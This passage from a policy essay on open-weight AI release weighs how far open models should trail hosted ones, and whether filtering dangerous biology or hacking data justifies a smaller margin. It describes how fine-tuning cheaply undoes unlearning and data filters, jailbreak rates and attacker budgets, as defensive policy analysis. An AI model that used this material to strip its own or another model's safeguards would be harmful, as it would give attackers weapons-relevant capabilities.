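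A very small benefit is enough to tip this calculation. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would save about 100,000 lives, as many as a year of AI-assisted bioterrorism would take. But the calculation is just as sensitive to a small harm. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which would probably be bad. If the net effect were to raise the toll by one part in 16,000, release would cause 100,000 deaths in addition to those from bioterrorism. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the decision depends on a judgement about whether release would raise or lower the toll.

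Greenblatt did not recommend campaigning for release at this level, describing it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but also opposed campaigning against it. Greenblatt thought open weights would probably do more harm than good at higher levels, such as when a model makes algorithmic progress in AI perhaps 1.5 times faster, or can copy itself and keep running without human help. The same was probably true of models that significantly speed up research on new biological weapons, though Greenblatt was less sure about those.

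The resulting threshold is considerably higher than most tiered policies imply. Larch can already help novices, so moving down one tier would keep its weights private, while Greenblatt's reasoning might favour publishing them despite a very large expected death toll. The developer couldn't use the lower figure for gpt-oss, because no public model is as capable as Larch.

### What benefits and defence do to the margin

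Tse and colleagues list four kinds of benefit from open weights: outsiders can check the models, researchers can study them, more people can use and adapt them, and power over AI is less concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that communities with few resources could otherwise be shut out of developing AI, and that people can keep sensitive data on their own devices. The report says the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

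To include these in the formula, let a published model do as much harm as the hosted one plus the extra benefit that publication brings. Suppose that a model at the hosted ceiling would do 100 units of harm a year through a public API. It does 50 through a filtered API and 4.5 through trusted access. With d still at 4 and an open scalar of 2, the margins are:

| Extra yearly benefit of publishing | Margin against a filtered API | Margin against trusted access |
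|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 22 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 150 | 0 | 1.5 months |

Benefits matter most in the comparison with trusted access, where the harm is so low that even a modest benefit is large by comparison. If publication brings over 150 units more benefit than hosting, the margin against a filtered API turns negative, with the strange result that the policy would let developers publish models too dangerous to host.

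The calculation should count only the benefits that releasing the weights adds beyond those of hosting the model. If a company gave outside safety researchers full access to a hosted model's internals, releasing the weights would add less benefit, so the margin should widen. Greenblatt agrees that better access for researchers would make the benefits of open weights substantially lower.

The assumed benefits of release also strongly affect which policy is best in Commey's comparison. When these benefits are in the lowest quarter of their range, permanent control is the best policy in 31.5% of cases, compared with 6.5% when they are in the highest quarter. Commey warns against letting the developer make this calculation. A company that sells access can gain from keeping a model closed, and one that wants to undercut a competitor can gain from publishing it, while misuse harms other people.

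Defence differs from the other benefits because it reduces the harm itself. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help. As a check, they suppose that defenders stop 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from the two lowest tiers of attacker. The total then falls from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion respectively, all still far above $1 billion.

If defence reduces harm by the same proportion under every form of access, the ratio between the harms stays the same, and so does the margin. Defence narrows the margin only if open weights help defenders more than a hosted service does. Suppose defenders stop 20% of the harm with a filtered API and 40% with the weights. The effective scalars are then 0.4 for the API and 1.2 for the weights, and the margin falls from 8 months to just over 6. If a trusted service helps defenders most, because it gives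 them the strongest model first, the margin against that service grows.

So supporters of open weights need to show that defenders achieve meaningfully more with open weights than with the best hosted alternative, not just that defenders use them.

### Are made-up inputs better than none?

A company that wanted to publish could set the open scalar at 1.2, the filtered scalar at 0.9 and the doubling time at three months, which gives a margin of just over one month. A worried critic could choose 5, 0.2 and eight months and get more than three years. No published measurement rules out either set of numbers, so stating the margin to the nearest month would make it look much more scientific than it is.

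But policies that avoid such numbers still imply them. If harm doubles every four months, a six-month delay makes sense only if open release does about 2.8 times as much harm as hosting (2<sup>6/4</sup>). Someone who thinks the ratio is ten should want a delay of more than a year. At present, the formula is probably most useful for working out the ratio that a proposed delay implies, because people who propose one then have to say how much more harm they think open release does.

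Errors in the scalars also change the margin fairly little. If the open scalar is 4 instead of 2, the margin grows by one doubling time, or four months. But the margin is proportional to the doubling time, so if harm doubles half as fast as assumed, the margin should be twice as long.

Better estimates are possible but take a lot of expert work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on expert estimates because the link between a model's abilities and real harm is too complex to calculate directly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, has ten risk factors and five levels of ability. Each expert must therefore give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them in at least one more round, a process that takes weeks or months.

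Experts may still disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast for a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 was 0.3%. A quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. Forecasters who had better predicted the results of a laboratory trial gave much the same answers as the rest, so past accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the forecasts. Experts can also be wrong about timing by years. Most participants in the institute's earlier survey thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

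The margin depends only on the ratio between open and hosted harm, so disagreement about the overall level of risk affects where both thresholds sit but not the margin between them. A host can measure part of that ratio now by testing how often jailbreaks work and how often fake customers pass its checks. If an outside auditor set the scalars before the developer tested its model, the developer would have less room to choose convenient ones. The doubling time of harm will take longer to establish because it requires several years of incident records, which reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and SB 53 may begin to supply.

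## Can removing dangerous capabilities justify a smaller margin?

The harm from publishing a model also depends on what it has learned. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, a host's filters have less to block, and publishing the model gives users fewer dangerous capabilities. The open-release threshold could then move up towards the hosted-deployment threshold.

Whether removing dangerous capabilities justifies a smaller margin depends on what the threshold measures. Limits based on general ability, training compute or months behind the closed frontier all assume that a more capable model is more dangerous. That assumption fails for a model that is strong in general but lacks knowledge of weapons biology, so its developer has a good case for a smaller margin. If a policy is instead based on how dangerous a maliciously fine-tuned copy is, the removal already lowers the model's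 score, and shrinking the margin as well would count the same benefit twice.

### Deep Ignorance

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons.

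To find those documents, they drew up a list of terms from about 24,000 scientific texts. The strict filter dropped every document with at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality set used last in training. A milder filter used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in that smaller set, and kept nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

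O'Brien and colleagues tested models on harmless background knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have got 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models never saw the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did not do measurably worse on unrelated tests, such as those of general knowledge and common sense.

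The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the subject removed from their training data for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

This is a big improvement on earlier methods, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of undoing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. The attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss could spend at least ten thousand times as much.

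Getting suitable data may be the harder part. The dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues relied on had cost over $200,000 to make, and they think good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That makes filtering much harder to undo than refusals, though only one group has to succeed.

Filtering didn't help when someone supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles how a model processes harmful material, stopped models from using the abstracts in this way. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

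This failure is probably less serious than it sounds. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document can also read it without a model. The risk depends on how much more that person could do with the model's help, which these questions don't measure.

### Larger effects, cheap recovery

Two later studies made filtering more effective, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, so a useful document could stay in the training data without its medical passages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about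 1/30. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as many tokens as it did after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a model that has already been trained. The filtered model was slightly worse at biology, the most closely related subject, but not noticeably worse at anything else.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents, but then used some of them at regular intervals during training to reduce the model's medical ability. Their model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the original training.

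Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which may matter more for biological risk. These models learn patterns from protein sequences, and scientists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but barely changed their performance on others. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of chip time. Some groups of viruses took much less fine-tuning than others, so an average across groups may not reflect the one that matters most.

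Cost may become a real obstacle to recovering removed capabilities in much larger models. When the protein models grew 4.6-fold, from 650 million to 3 billion weights, the cost of recovery rose three- to sixfold. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost about $80,000. That would deter most amateurs but not the attacker OpenAI imagines. However, this estimate extrapolates very far, and from a different kind of model.

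The reason filtered models resist fine-tuning is also in some doubt. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that taking information out doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. In its tests on the Deep Ignorance models, the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse after a change that required few resources and left the models' behaviour the same. The result applies to one kind of attack with a small budget, but it is a good reason to measure each model's resistance rather than infer it from the training data.

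### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove hacking capabilities from a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model on 24 October 2026 and published the weights in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, according to Moonshot, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this extra training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. For the published version, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

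Moonshot then compared the published version with a similar one that had kept the security material. Each had three attempts per task to build a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version 81.0%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

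The extra training added 57.5 points to Kimi K3's score with the security material and 48 without it, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Much of the rest probably came from general improvements in coding and in carrying out long tasks. General weaknesses also held gpt-oss back at hacking, and a developer that fixes such weaknesses for ordinary programmers will also make its model better at hacking.

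The comparison may understate what removal can do. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so removal could affect the hardest attacks more than the drop in score suggests. Moonshot also started from a finished model, and Kimi K3 may already have learned a good deal about security. Deep Ignorance kept the material out of training from the beginning, but nobody has published a comparable test for hacking on a model of this size.

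However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the 9.5-point reduction would remain if someone trained the published model on security tasks again.

Moonshot didn't rely on the removal alone to justify publication. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. Maier reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models in hacking ability, and that those models had been public for at least three months. On Raschka's index of general ability, the model was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If both figures are right, it trails further in hacking than in general ability, as one would expect if the removal had some effect.

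### Safeguards added after training

Removing an ability from a finished model would be much more convenient than training the model again. Researchers have repeatedly thought they had found a way to make such a removal last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to withstand the attacks it considered.

Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that study and another found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model noticeably worse at other things.

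Newer methods are not much harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues found that people could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi found that applying unlearning to a model they had already filtered raised the amount of fine-tuning needed by less than half. Post-training safeguards can still be worth adding, since circuit breaking addresses a weakness that filtering doesn't, but they don't justify a higher open-release threshold.

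O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on false biology, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests.

### Crediting only what survives

A workable rule is to credit only the reduction in danger that survives the worst-case test. Let u be the score of the most dangerous version testers can make of the model without the removal, and w the score of the most dangerous version they can make with it. The credit is

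u − w

The calculation doesn't use the score of the model as released. In these invented examples, u is 90 and the policy forbids publication at 80 or above.

| What the developer did | Score as released | Score after the worst-case test (w) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned biology after training | 50 | 89 | 1 |
| Filtered biology from the start | 50 | 72 | 18 |
| Removed hacking material late in training | 81 | 88 | 2 |

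The two biology models look equally safe as released, but the developer could publish only the filtered one, and only if an 8-point buffer is large enough.

The test has to check whether the removed capability can be restored. The developer is well placed to do this because it knows exactly which documents it left out and can fine-tune a copy of the model on them, a step that OpenAI skipped with gpt-oss. Testers should also give the model relevant documents in the prompt or through a search tool, and compare people who have the documents and the model with people who have only the documents. Without this comparison, the test would attribute to the model what people could do with the documents alone.

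The credit should also be based on the strongest attacker the policy considers. A barrier that costs $100 to overcome would barely hinder a funded team. The scarcity of good data deserves some credit, but only if the developer has checked that the data is scarce. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data is already public.

Measuring u can be expensive because it may require training a second model without the filter. Developers don't need u under a policy that only requires w to be below 80. They need it only to claim a smaller margin under a rule based on general ability, compute or time, and they could then estimate it from a pair of smaller models. That estimate would be rough, since the effect of filtering changes with model size.

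Suppose a policy requires open weights to trail the closed frontier by eight months, and closed models gain 3 points a month on both the biology test and the hacking test. The 18 points of credit for filtering biology would then cut the delay for biology by six months, to two. If the same model earned only 2 points for hacking, its delay there would still be a little over seven months. The developer would have to wait that long to release the model, because people download the whole model.

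### Why biology benefits more

Under this rule, removing capabilities will probably justify a larger cut in the margin for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that a model picks up from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. Hacking ability is also easier to restore through practice, because the results of each attempt come quickly.

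O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between a model's knowledge and its tendencies. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but they cite earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A scheme should therefore not automatically allow a smaller margin for filtering aimed at a model's behaviour.

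The advantage for biology could shrink as models improve. Thinking Machines concedes that a capable model might deduce what the filter removed, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the Deep Ignorance models, so experiments on those models provide little evidence about whether a model of its size could deduce the removed knowledge.

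Larch's developer can't use any of this without training a new model, because Larch has already learned the dangerous biology and the effects of removing knowledge after training don't last. Training a replacement on filtered data would take roughly another 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the developer would find out only at the end whether the filtering had worked well enough to publish the model.

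For its next model, the developer could try a technique that Maiwald and colleagues describe, in which training confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights. The developer could host the complete model for vetted biologists and publish a copy with that part removed. The two versions could have almost the same general ability but differ greatly in biology. Researchers have tried this on language models with up to 5 billion weights. The published copy would still have to pass the same worst-case test.
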